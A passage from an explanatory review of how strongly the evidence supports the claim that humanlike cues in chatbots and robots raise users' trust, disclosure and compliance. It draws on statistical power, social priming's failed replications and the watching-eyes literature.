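# Humanlike cues in AI systems and their effect on trust, disclosure and compliance: how strong the evidence is

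## What is claimed and how it can be tested

A humanlike cue is a feature that makes a machine resemble a person, such as a face, a first name, a voice, an emoji or warm wording. Companies put these cues into chatbots (programs that hold a conversation with their users), voice assistants and robots, often to make them more pleasant to use. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings or a personality, to the machine. Researchers have studied the two together since the 1990s, when the theory that people treat computers socially led to the field's first experiments. The subject has become more important since then because over a billion people now use AI systems that imitate human conversation.

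Much writing on the risks of AI assumes that humanlike cues, such as a friendly face or a sympathetic sentence, lead users to trust a system more than it deserves, confide in it and do what it suggests. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) describe the worry that anthropomorphism may lead to misplaced trust and leave people more open to persuasion, emotional attachment and over-reliance, but they treat it as a hypothesis. Others treat it as settled. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) gives anthropomorphic cues "a central role in sustaining trust" and ranks surface cues in general above transparency, accountability and fairness. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) concludes that anthropomorphism increases trust and also encourages misplaced trust.

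*From Fixed to Flexible* relies partly on the finding that participants reported more trust in automation after talking to a chatbot than before. The chatbot's humanlike manner could have caused this rise, but so could a pleasant session with a program that worked. To tell which, researchers need a second group that uses the same chatbot without the humanlike manner.

### The chain, link by link

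The claim is that a humanlike cue makes people anthropomorphise the system more, which raises their stated trust (trust as they report it on a questionnaire), which in turn changes their behaviour.

In an invented example, a travel insurer runs a chatbot that helps customers choose a policy. Half the customers, picked at random, get a version called "Policy Assistant", which has a gear icon and writes in flat sentences. The other half get "Nora", which has a drawn face and makes remarks like "Lisbon in May, lovely choice!" Both versions give the same advice and state at the top that the customer is talking to a machine.

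To test the first link, the insurer asks customers to rate how humanlike the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. For the second, it asks how much they trust the chatbot. For the last, it has to measure what customers do by counting how many buy the recommended policy, how many answer an optional question about their health, and how many fill in a feedback form because the chatbot asked. Suppose Nora scores 3.4 for humanlikeness against 2.6 for the gear icon, stated trust is 3.6 against 3.5, and 41% of each group buy the recommended policy. An analyst who looked only at the humanlikeness ratings would wrongly conclude that the design had succeeded. This result is plausible, because customers can notice the face and still choose on price.

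Even if every link between cue and behaviour holds, the effect shrinks at each step. For example, a cue might raise anthropomorphism by 0.8 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). Each standard deviation of anthropomorphism might then raise stated trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of stated trust might shift behaviour by the same amount. If these effects are linear and the cue affects behaviour in no other way, it shifts behaviour by 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072 standard deviations, which is tiny.

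The cue may well affect behaviour in other ways too. A cartoon face might make the insurer look unserious, so that fewer people take the advice. A customer might fill in the form out of politeness while distrusting everything Nora recommends. So a strong result at the first link is compatible with almost any result at the last, including one in the opposite direction. The only direct test is to vary the cue and measure the behaviour. A finding that the customers who found Nora most humanlike also trusted it most is weak evidence, because people who like gadgets may rate it highly on both.

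### Cues are not the same as identity framing

Some experiments use identity framing, which means telling people, truly or falsely, that they are dealing with a human or a machine. The insurer would be testing identity framing if it told half of Nora's customers that Nora was an employee in the Leeds office and changed nothing else. A difference between the groups would show that people treat humans and machines differently, but it would show very little about how a face or an emoji affects people who know they are dealing with a machine.

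If an experimenter gives a chatbot a photograph and a surname but doesn't tell participants that it is a chatbot, some will think they are talking to a person. The experiment then can't separate the effect of the humanlike cues from the effect of that belief. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoided this problem by telling every participant that the partner was an AI system.

The vocabulary is also confusing. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) uses "identity cue" to mean a name, either "bot#156" or "David", which is a humanlike cue in the ordinary sense. Its experiment combines each name with each type of picture (a computer or a photograph of a human) and each communication style (machinelike or humanlike). The eight resulting versions let the researchers estimate the effect of each cue separately. The insurer could not do this because it changed the name, face and wording all at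 once.

### What counts as trust

People show trust behaviour when they give up or risk something by relying on another party, such as by sending money to a partner who may keep it. Compliance is doing what the system asks or advises. The two overlap when the person has something at stake in following the advice, but people also comply with trivial requests out of habit or courtesy. Disclosure here means telling the system personal information, not a company telling users that its agent is an AI.

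Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, argue that attitudes should be measured with questionnaires and behaviour by observation, and that neither method can replace the other. One behavioural measure they describe is "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 by the machine and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. They also cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also notes a discrepancy between self-report and behaviour in several of the studies it covers.

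Many researchers do not clearly define trust. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found notable inconsistencies in how they define and measure it. Of the 23 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), seven defined trust, eight described it without defining it, and eight did neither. Two papers that both report "an effect on trust" may therefore have measured different things, so a reader has to check what each one measured.

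### Effect sizes and sample sizes

The size of an effect is usually measured by d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If humanlikeness ratings have a standard deviation of 1, Nora's lead of 0.8 points is d = 0.8. When scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who saw the cue scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't 64% of the time if d = 0.5, 56% if d = 0.2 and 53% if d = 0.1, compared with 50% if the cue has no effect.

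An experiment gives only an estimate of d, and a 95% confidence interval shows how imprecise that estimate is. The interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With 30 people per group and an observed d of 0.3, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the cue might lower the outcome, have no effect or raise it a great deal. With 393 people per group and the same observed d, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44.

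By convention researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time with a cue that did nothing. Power is the probability that a study reaches significance when an effect of a given size exists. For two equal groups and the customary 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

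The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.5 the formula gives 63, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises this to 64. Because the formula divides by d squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| True effect (d) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 30 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 48% |
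| 0.2 | 393 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 7% |

A common rule of thumb is to use thirty people per group, but that gives a study only a 48% chance of detecting a medium effect, which *Meaningful Associations Redux* compares to a coin flip. Detecting the effect of 0.072 at the end of Nora's chain would take about 3,000 people per group.

Experiments with robots have mostly used small samples. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) collected meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) of human-robot experiments. Among those that reported a median sample size, it ranged from 21 to 37 participants. An experiment that splits 37 people into two groups has 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.9 or larger. Designs in which every participant meets both versions need fewer people, but Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered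 Experiments?*, calculates that even these need more than 50 to detect an effect of d = 0.4.

### Why small studies overstate effects

A significant result from a small study can greatly overstate the true effect. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a study with two groups of 33 and a true effect of d = 0.20. The study has 13% power. An observed effect must exceed 0.49 to reach significance, so any significant result overstates the size of the effect. On average the overstatement is about threefold, and 2% of significant results point in the wrong direction.

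Chance findings mislead readers mainly because of publication bias, the tendency of positive results to reach journals more often than null ones. Readers therefore see mostly the results that were positive by luck. Analysts can also make such results more likely by p-hacking, which Brysbaert describes as reworking an analysis until an almost significant result becomes significant. A chatbot study offers many opportunities for this, because analysts can examine several trust questions and several cues, and look at men and women separately. Leichtmann and colleagues calculate that five independent tests of a cue with no effect have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

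Researchers can preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. This lets readers distinguish a prediction from a chance finding, but it doesn't make up for a small sample.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains how unreliable measures shrink the observed differences between groups. A single yes-or-no choice is usually noisier than a twelve-question trust scale, so when a cue changes scores on the scale but not the choice, some of that gap may be due to measurement noise. The remedy is to use a larger sample or have each participant make several choices. The questionnaire is not a substitute, because it measures reported trust rather than behaviour.

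### Averages and null results

Pooling many studies increases the sample size. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), a meta-analysis of text chatbots, combines 800 effect sizes from 199 datasets and 41,642 participants. It finds an average effect of 0.36 (in g, which is d with a correction for small samples), with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.44. This is respectable evidence that humanlike cues have some effect. But the outcomes include attitude, perception, affect, rapport, trust and behaviour, so the average mixes different steps in the chain from cue to behaviour and does not estimate the effect on behaviour itself. The average dataset had about 209 people, which gives a two-group comparison roughly 30% power to detect d = 0.2. The search included unpublished work, which should reduce publication bias but not eliminate it.

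An average can also hide heterogeneity, which is variation in the true effect from study to study, beyond sampling error. A cue might help in one country or task and backfire in another. This is a real possibility, but Leichtmann and colleagues point out that, without a theory of which conditions matter, a defender can explain away any failed replication by citing one of the countless differences between the two studies, which makes the claim impossible to refute.

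A non-significant result does not show that a cue has no effect, since a study with very low statistical power produces one nearly every time, even when the cue has an effect. Researchers who want to argue that an effect is absent use an equivalence test. They fix in advance the smallest effect they would care about, say d = 0.20, and test whether the data rule out effects that large or larger in either direction. If the true effect is zero, the test needs about 430 people per group for 80% power. Passing it does not rule out smaller effects, such as d = 0.1.

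### A standard for the evidence

Any claim that a humanlike cue changes what people do must meet five requirements. These guard against the errors described above, but they suit short experiments better than studies of long relationships. A single session cannot show how a year with a companion chatbot affects someone.

1. Random assignment to the cue or its absence, with everything else, including what people believe about their partner's identity, held constant.
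2. A behavioural outcome: money sent, advice followed, a request granted, personal information given. Ratings of humanlikeness or trust count as evidence for the earlier links only.
3. Adequate power for an effect of realistic size. For d = 0.2 that means nearly 800 people in a simple two-group design.
4. Preregistration of the hypothesis and the analysis.
5. Independent replication, preferably a close one, in which a different team keeps the original methods as nearly as possible. Social priming, the claim that incidental exposure to a cue changes later judgement or behaviour, had many significant results in print before independent laboratories repeated the experiments and found almost nothing.

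## Social priming and its failed replications

Social priming grew out of an older finding called semantic priming. People who have just read the word "nurse" recognise "doctor" faster than people who have just read "cat". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one makes the others easier to reach. In social priming, the activated concept also affects what a person thinks, feels or does. Someone who has been reading about old people should be quicker to recognise the word "slow", which is semantic priming, and should also walk more slowly, which is social priming. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field's replications, counts only studies that test for this further effect.

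The walking example comes from an experiment reported in *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996). Students rearranged scrambled words into sentences. Some got words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", and others got neutral ones. An assistant with a stopwatch then timed each student walking down the corridor, and those given the old-age words walked more slowly. The students could see the words, but the claim was that they did not know what the words were for or that the words affected them, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a prominent critic of this research, explains in Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026).

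Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students, twice as many as Bargh and colleagues had tested. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and sealed the word task in an envelope, so the experimenter didn't know which version a student had. Students who read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor, and the others took 6.39.

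Doyen and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 50 students, in which the experimenters knew who had read the old-age words. The researchers told half the experimenters that those students would walk slowly and the other half that they would walk fast. When experimenters expected slow walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for the old-age group and 6.52 for the other students. When they expected fast walking, the sensors showed no difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatches showed the old-age group walking faster. Expectations seem to have changed both how students walked and how experimenters timed them. Each set of experimenters tested only about 25 students, so this result is much less secure than the first experiment's failure to find an effect with 120. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one other attempt to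 repeat the walking study, which also failed.

In another famous experiment, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that people who had imagined being a professor did 13% better on a trivia test than people who had imagined being a soccer hooligan. Dijksterhuis later volunteered the study for a registered replication report, in which many laboratories follow one protocol, fixed in advance, and publish the pooled result whatever it is. He helped write the protocol and reviewed the trivia questions. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, analysed 4,493 students from the 23 laboratories that met all the entry criteria and found that the two groups' scores differed by 0.14%. Dijksterhuis and colleagues had seen the effect only among men in two unpublished reruns, but the replication found no such difference between men and women.

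### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla and colleagues searched for every close replication of a social priming result published in a peer-reviewed journal, because a single failed replication may be due to chance and critics may cite failures selectively. They found 70, covering 49 original findings. The replications tested 30,372 people in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies.

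In 94% of the replications the effect was smaller than in the original, and only 17% (12 of 70) found a significant effect in the original direction. The average effect fell from d = 0.72 to d = 0.14. Even that second figure is misleading, because it mixes two very different sets of results:

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% confidence interval) |
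|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

If all the effects that the independent teams tested were zero, one test in 40 would still come out significant in the original direction by chance. Fifty-two tests would produce 1.3 such results on average, with a 27% chance of none. So the independent results look like what we would expect if the effects were zero.

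Low power is a poor explanation for these failures. The median replication had 126 participants, which gives a simple two-group design about 98% power to detect d = 0.72. If the effects were real but much smaller, say d = 0.1, most individual replications would miss them, but the pooled average would not be 0.002 with an upper limit of 0.03.

The original studies had a median of 57 participants. With 57 people split between two groups, an observed effect has to exceed about d = 0.53 to reach significance, so publication bias alone could explain large published effects.

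The original authors may have succeeded where nobody else did because they had a skill that others lacked, as the psychologist Roy Baumeister has suggested of experimenters in general. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that over 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. Selective reporting, flexible analysis and the experimenter effects that Doyen and colleagues described are more likely explanations. The twelve successful replications had a median of 60 participants, against 132 for the unsuccessful ones, and only one of the twelve was preregistered. This pattern suggests those explanations, but it doesn't show what happened in any particular laboratory.

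The review's choice of findings is a weakness, because independent teams tested 35 of the 49 and may have picked ones they already doubted. An average effect of zero across those 35 also doesn't prove that every prime fails. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this, but argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in social priming.

### Hostility and money

The same problem appears with other primes and outcomes. In 1979 Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many of them about hostile acts, and then read about a man named Donald whose behaviour was ambiguous. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2018 Randy McCarthy and colleagues repeated this in the *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, whose main analysis covered 22 laboratories and 5,610 people. The difference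 was 0.08 points (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16), which is just distinguishable from zero and less than a thirtieth of the original effect. On a second measure, ratings of various ambiguous acts, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

Participants in that project sat in lecture halls in groups of at least 50, whereas Srull and Wyer had tested four to eight people at a time. Wyer had warned beforehand that this difference might matter. So McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, moved the study into laboratories at 29 sites. Researchers at each site ran a close replication and a second version, with sentences and a story they had written and tested for their own students. The effect was d = 0.09 in the close replication and d = 0.05 in the local version, and neither differed significantly from zero. The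 interval for the close replication reaches 0.22, so a small effect remains possible. But detecting an effect of 0.09 would take nearly 2,000 people per group, too many for an ordinary laboratory.

Money priming is harder to judge. Experimenters remind people of money, for example by showing them banknotes or having them count cash, and then measure something else, such as their willingness to help. Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming*, combined 246 experiments and found an average effect of g = 0.31. Published experiments averaged 0.42 and unpublished ones 0.15. The 47 preregistered experiments averaged 0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.05.

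Lodder and colleagues caution against dismissing the whole field because of the preregistered experiments. Of those 47 experiments, 38 measured the same attitude, support for the existing social system, and only one measured behaviour. In thirteen laboratory experiments, people handled money and researchers then measured their behaviour. The average effect was very large (g = 0.92), without clear signs of publication bias. After correction the estimate was 0.77, though with an interval from 0.08 to 1.46. The preregistered tests therefore weaken the claim about political attitudes more than the claims about behaviour.

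There is also some larger-scale evidence on behaviour. *Show Me the Money* (Caruso, Shapira and Landy, 2017) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,649 people, one of which included a task measuring persistence. According to Lodder and colleagues, none of the five ways of reminding people of money consistently affected the outcomes.

The reported effects of motivational pictures are also implausibly large. In one experiment, call-centre staff raised nearly 30% more money when they saw a photograph of a woman winning a race. A meta-analysis of such studies in workplaces and other everyday settings reported an average effect of d = 0.68. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, point out that this is twice the average effect of explicitly setting people a goal (0.34). A subtle cue is unlikely to work better than an explicit goal.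 Their analysis of 13 effects from 683 people found low statistical power and suggestive evidence of publication bias.

### The case for the defence

Some researchers still think social priming is real, and a large body of data supports them. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered 351 studies that compared a prime with a neutral control and measured behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.37. Unpublished reports averaged 0.26, which was lower than the average for published ones.

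Dai and colleagues knew that publication bias could inflate these figures, so they estimated what would remain after several corrections:

| Correction | Assumption | Corrected d |
|---|---|---|
| PET | The effect changes in a straight line with a study's standard error, so analysts can extrapolate to a perfectly precise study | 0.15 |
| PEESE | The same idea, with a curve instead of a line | 0.29 |
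| Selection model, two-sided | Studies with significant results in either direction are much likelier to appear | 0.27 |
| Selection model, one-sided | Only significant results in the predicted direction have this advantage | 0.03 |
| Sensitivity analysis, two-sided | Significant results are 10,000 times as likely to appear | 0.14 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that the effect is real and robust. Four of the five corrections leave a clear effect, though mostly a small one. Which correction to believe depends largely on which kind of bias is realistic. Dai and colleagues prefer the two-sided selection model because the effects in their data run from negative to positive. But they coded an effect as positive when it went the way the theory predicted, and researchers who predict slower walking have little reason to publish a finding of faster walking. A one-sided filter seems at least as realistic,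 and correcting for a severe one almost eliminates the effect. However, a one-sided version of the sensitivity analysis supports their conclusion, since it still left a significant effect. Unlike the selection model, that method also allows for several results coming from one study.

The preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection gave an average effect of d = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.24. Dai and colleagues discount this result because it rests on only 13 effects, most of them from replications. They add that replicators can make choices that favour a null result, and that journals may now prefer failed replications to successful ones. They are right that 13 effects with such a wide interval settle little. But Mac Giolla and colleagues also found an average of 0.02 for preregistered replications, and Lodder and colleagues found 0.01. These collections may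 share some studies, so they don't count as three independent confirmations, but defenders of social priming still need preregistered successes to counter them.

Other defenders appeal to hidden moderators, which are unknown conditions that a prime needs to work. Kathleen Vohs, whose experiments started the research on money priming, suggested that money might mean different things to participants in different samples. A hidden moderator could explain any single failure, but it could explain all 52 independent failures only if the necessary condition was missing every time. If the condition had been present in some laboratories and absent in others, the results would have varied more than expected by chance, but Mac Giolla and colleagues found almost no such variation. The professor and hostility projects also took advice from the original researchers, who could have named the conditions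 that mattered.

In Replication Index's *Priming*, Schimmack lists thirty objections to Dai and colleagues. The most important is that an average above zero does not identify a single experiment that reliably works. Dai and colleagues' own figures support this, since the variation they report implies that the true effects of different priming experiments range from about −0.4 to 1.15, if those effects follow a normal distribution. A researcher planning a new study could not tell from the average whether to expect a large effect, none or a reversal. Schimmack also argues that Dai and colleagues apply a double standard when they accept positive results from studies without preregistration but treat preregistered failures as inconclusive. Only three of their 224 reports mentioned preregistration.

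Some of the thirty objections are weaker. Schimmack treats excluding participants and using control variables as warning signs, but Dai and colleagues checked both and found no significantly larger effects in studies with these features. Schimmack also asks why the leading defenders no longer run priming experiments. They may have lost interest, funding or patience, so their stopping is weak evidence against priming. Another post, Replication Index's *Priming MAY Work (Dai …. Albarracin, 2023, Psych Bull)*, relies largely on an evaluation that Schimmack asked ChatGPT to write. The post does include a fair challenge, which is to say in advance when priming works and then show it in a large preregistered study.

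On present evidence, the independent replications deserve more weight than the corrected averages. These averages depend on guesses about how many studies are missing and why, which registered replication reports don't need because they have no missing studies. Some primes may still have small effects, but nobody has shown which ones do.

### Is a chatbot's face a prime?

One can reasonably argue that humanlike cues on machines are primes. The drawn face of Nora, the insurer's chatbot, gives customers no information about the quality of the policy, and they know that Nora is a machine. If the face still makes them buy the policy, it may do so by activating the concept of a person and the habits people follow with one another. Bargh and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for words about old age. If it failed for words about old age, professors and hostility, that is good reason to doubt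 it for drawings.

The comparison fails because Nora's face belongs to the party giving the advice. Shanks and Vadillo describe a prime as a signal that is superficially unrelated to the task. O'Donnell and colleagues made their prime seem unrelated by telling participants that the professor exercise and the trivia test belonged to different students' projects. If Nora kept her gear icon, a poster of a smiling woman on the wall behind the customer's computer would be closer to a prime. The pictures of watching eyes that researchers have hung near collection boxes are more like that poster than like Nora's face.

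Because the face is Nora's, it can affect customers without priming. They may like her more or find it awkward to refuse her. They may infer that the company has spent money on the service, or that it is treating a serious purchase as a game. People often respond to each other's manners and appearance in these ways, and the failed replications did not test such responses. Schimmack accepts that cues can influence people who notice them, and objects only to claims of influence outside awareness. A chatbot's cues also stay on the screen throughout the conversation, whereas the old-age words were gone before the walk began. The average of d = 0.002 therefore poorly predicts the effect of a face or a warm sentence in a chatbot.

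The history of priming is a better guide to how far readers should trust the published numbers. The pooled effect of humanlike cues in text chatbots, g = 0.36, is almost the same as the 0.37 that Dai and colleagues found for priming. Priming shows that an average of that size, even one based on hundreds of results, does not guarantee that independent teams will find the effect. However, the chatbot datasets average about 209 people, and a two-group study of that size can reach significance with an effect of about 0.27, so journals' preference for significant results inflates the chatbot findings less than it did those in priming. Robot experiments are more vulnerable to this inflation, since the medians collected by Leichtmann and colleagues range from 21 to 37 participants, compared with 57 for the original priming studies.

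A meta-analysis that Dai and colleagues cite puts the effect of semantic priming at d = 0.80, even for words that people see too briefly to notice. The early step in the theory, from cue to concept, was therefore well supported, but the later step, from concept to behaviour, still failed in independent tests. Similarly, a chatbot designer who shows that a face raises ratings of humanlikeness has not yet shown that it changes users' behaviour.

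Like social priming studies, studies of humanlike cues can be distorted by flexible outcomes and analyses, especially when researchers search for subgroups in which a cue works. In Lodder and colleagues' data, experiments that predicted money priming would work mainly in a particular group or condition reported an average effect of 0.52 there, compared with 0.27 for experiments on the simple effect. Some of those predictions may have been sound, but the men-only professor effect shows how easily such a pattern can vanish in a larger sample. A claim that emojis persuade only lonely users, for example, would need its own preregistered test.

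The experimenter's expectations matter less when people chat online, because nobody is in the room to pass them on. They remain a problem when a researcher greets participants or operates a robot. Online participants can still guess the purpose of a study, especially if they see a chatbot with a smiling face and then answer a series of questions about trust. Measuring behaviour reduces the effect of these guesses on the results but doesn't stop participants from guessing.

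An experiment could test the disagreement over mechanism directly. One group would see the drawn face as Nora's portrait, a second would see the same face in an unrelated advertisement beside the chat, and a third would see no face. If only the portrait changed what people bought, priming would be a poor explanation. If the face had the same effect in both places, customers would be responding to the mere sight of a face, and social priming's record of failed replications would be a strong reason to ask for an independent replication before believing the result.

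## Pictures of watching eyes

Psychologists have often tested whether people behave better near a picture of a pair of eyes, even when they know that nobody is looking. They call this the watching eyes effect. It is the best-tested claim that an image of part of a face changes behaviour. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis that draws on 91 articles.

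The effect became well known through the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, had people play it on computers. When the screen showed stylised eyespots, almost twice as many players gave something.

A year later the effect seemed to hold outside the laboratory. Members of the psychology division at Newcastle University paid for their tea and coffee through an honesty box. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) added a banner to the price list that showed eyes one week and flowers the next, for ten weeks. None of the division's 48 members reported noticing the purpose. The researchers couldn't see who paid, so they divided each week's takings by the amount of milk used. Takings were 42p per litre of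 milk in the weeks with eyes and 15p in the weeks with flowers.

Bateson and colleagues attributed this to an automatic concern for reputation. People who think others can see them have good reason to behave well, because a bad reputation can harm them. The brain contains cells that respond specifically to faces and eyes, so a photocopied pair of eyes might trigger the same concern even if nobody believes the photocopy can see. This explanation is similar to the theory behind social priming.

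The coffee-room result rests on only ten weekly totals. Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, point out that the pictures alternated instead of appearing in random order, and that nobody knows whether most people paid a little more or a few people paid a lot more. The pictures that raters found most watchful were also the most frightening, and both qualities were associated with higher takings. Correcting for unequal variances raised the p-value from 0.011 to 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. That change matters less than the problems with the design, because another of their tests still found a significant difference. Their own experiment with 138 students found no effect of eyes, but it asked about imagined situations, such as lending notes to a fellow student, so it was not a close replication.

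### Generosity

*The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game* (Nettle, Harper and colleagues, 2013) examined whether eyes change the average amount people give and whether they change the share of people who give anything. Across seven studies with 887 people, eyes had almost no effect on the average amount (d = 0.04), but 79% of people gave something with eyes present, compared with 73% without. In the team's own experiment, one of the seven, fewer people gave nothing when there were eyes on the wall, but fewer also gave more than half. Nettle and colleagues suggested that eyes make people less likely to give extreme amounts rather than more generous.

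The psychologist Stefanie Northover and colleagues then carried out a larger meta-analysis of each outcome, which Northover summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Most of the experiments were dictator games or studies in which people could donate part of their payment to charity. The researchers found no significant effect on how much people gave, across 26 experiments with 2,732 people, or on whether they gave anything, across 27 experiments with 19,512 people.

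*Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016) gives effect sizes of 0.03 for the amount given and 0.13 for whether people gave anything, but does not state the units. The two are probably on different scales, because one outcome is a sum of money and the other is yes or no. If 0.13 is a log odds ratio, a common measure for yes-or-no outcomes, the effect would raise the share of people who give from 70% to about 73%. Either way, the effects are much smaller than the near doubling Haley and Fessler reported.

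Northover also lists conditions under which single studies found an effect: on men but not women, on behaviour towards members of one's own group but not outsiders, or only when people saw the eyes briefly. One study found an effect when few people were around, and another when many were. The meta-analyses did not test these conditions, so some of these effects may be real. But the exceptions differ from study to study and researchers have rarely replicated them, which we would also expect if researchers had searched null results for subgroups that showed an effect.

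Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, tested brief exposure to pictures of eyes in a preregistered dictator game with 355 students. One group saw eyes on the screen just before deciding how to divide $10, another saw a blank background, and a third knew that everyone in the session would see their decisions on a board. The amounts given did not differ significantly between the groups.

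This is weaker evidence against an effect of watching eyes than it looks. Real publicity didn't increase giving either, so a drawing had little chance of doing so. More than half the students gave $5, an even split, which left little room for giving to increase. With about 115 people in each of the two relevant groups, the study also had only about 62% power to detect an effect of d = 0.30, the size Nettle and colleagues calculated for the amounts given in Haley and Fessler's experiment.

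Rotella and colleagues also measured whether students felt observed. Those whose decisions were public felt more observed than the others, but those who saw eyes did not feel more observed than those who saw a blank screen, and their average was slightly lower. The students answered several minutes after seeing the eyes, so a brief feeling could have faded. But Nettle and colleagues had also found no difference in how anonymous people felt with and without eyes. Pfattheicher and Keller did find a difference when they asked people to imagine wearing an embarrassing T-shirt in public. Those whose page had eyes printed on it thought more strangers would notice the shirt. It is still unclear whether pictures of eyes make people feel watched, which the rest of the theory depends on.

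One experiment also came close to testing trust. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to send back. Fehr and Schneider (2007) showed eyes to the trustees, and according to Nettle and colleagues this had no effect. But the experiment measured how trustworthy people were when shown the eyes, rather than how much they trusted others.

### Littering, lying and theft

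The main evidence for the effect now comes from studies of antisocial behaviour. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments, with 2,035 participants by their count, and reported that eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. They had predicted a clearer effect on antisocial behaviour than on generosity. Someone caught dropping litter looks bad to almost everyone, whereas very generous people gain little extra credit and sometimes lose some, so concern for reputation doesn't always push people to give more.

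The 35% is a reduction in odds, not in the share of people who misbehave. If 40% of people would normally drop litter, an odds ratio of 0.65 lowers that to 30%, a reduction of a quarter. That would still be a large effect for a poster.

The estimate also depends on the choice of studies and model:

| Experiments included | One true effect assumed | True effects allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 12, without three that used signs with written warnings | 35% lower odds | 36% lower odds |
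| All 15 | 12% lower odds | 35% lower odds |

The 12% figure is low because it comes from a model that assumes the same true effect in every experiment. That model gives most weight to the largest study, a campaign against dog fouling that found almost no effect. The results vary far more than chance would explain, so a model that allows the effect to differ between experiments is the better choice. Its 95% confidence interval for all 15 experiments is about 10% to 53%.

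The results also differ by type of misconduct, so the 35% average should not be read as a general effect. All five littering experiments found less litter with eyes present, and in four of them the interval excludes zero. None of the four experiments on dishonesty found a clear effect. In another experiment, more drivers left their engines idling when there were eyes. Bateson and Nettle also co-wrote the papers behind three of the four clear littering results, so the best evidence comes largely from the team that ran the coffee-room study.

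Dear and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but one of their checks, the PET correction, gave an absurd log odds ratio of −3.14, meaning that eyes would cut the odds of antisocial behaviour by 96%. A correction for bias should not normally make an effect seven times larger. Dear and colleagues warn against relying on this method and say that early studies may have exaggerated the effect. They also mention that real CCTV cameras reduce crime by only 16%. Crime and littering are different, but it would be surprising if a picture of eyes worked twice as well as a camera.

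### Does the setting matter?

Daniel Nettle, one of the coffee-room researchers, explains the mixed results differently in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*. He expects pictures of eyes to have an effect when people face a real decision, don't know they are in an experiment, have few real people around them and would not usually behave well. Someone playing a dictator game knows that an experimenter is studying them and usually gives a fair amount anyway, so adding a picture of eyes may change nothing. Nettle argues that Northover's meta-analysis covered only studies of this kind, and that nobody, to his knowledge, has directly repeated the coffee-room experiment.

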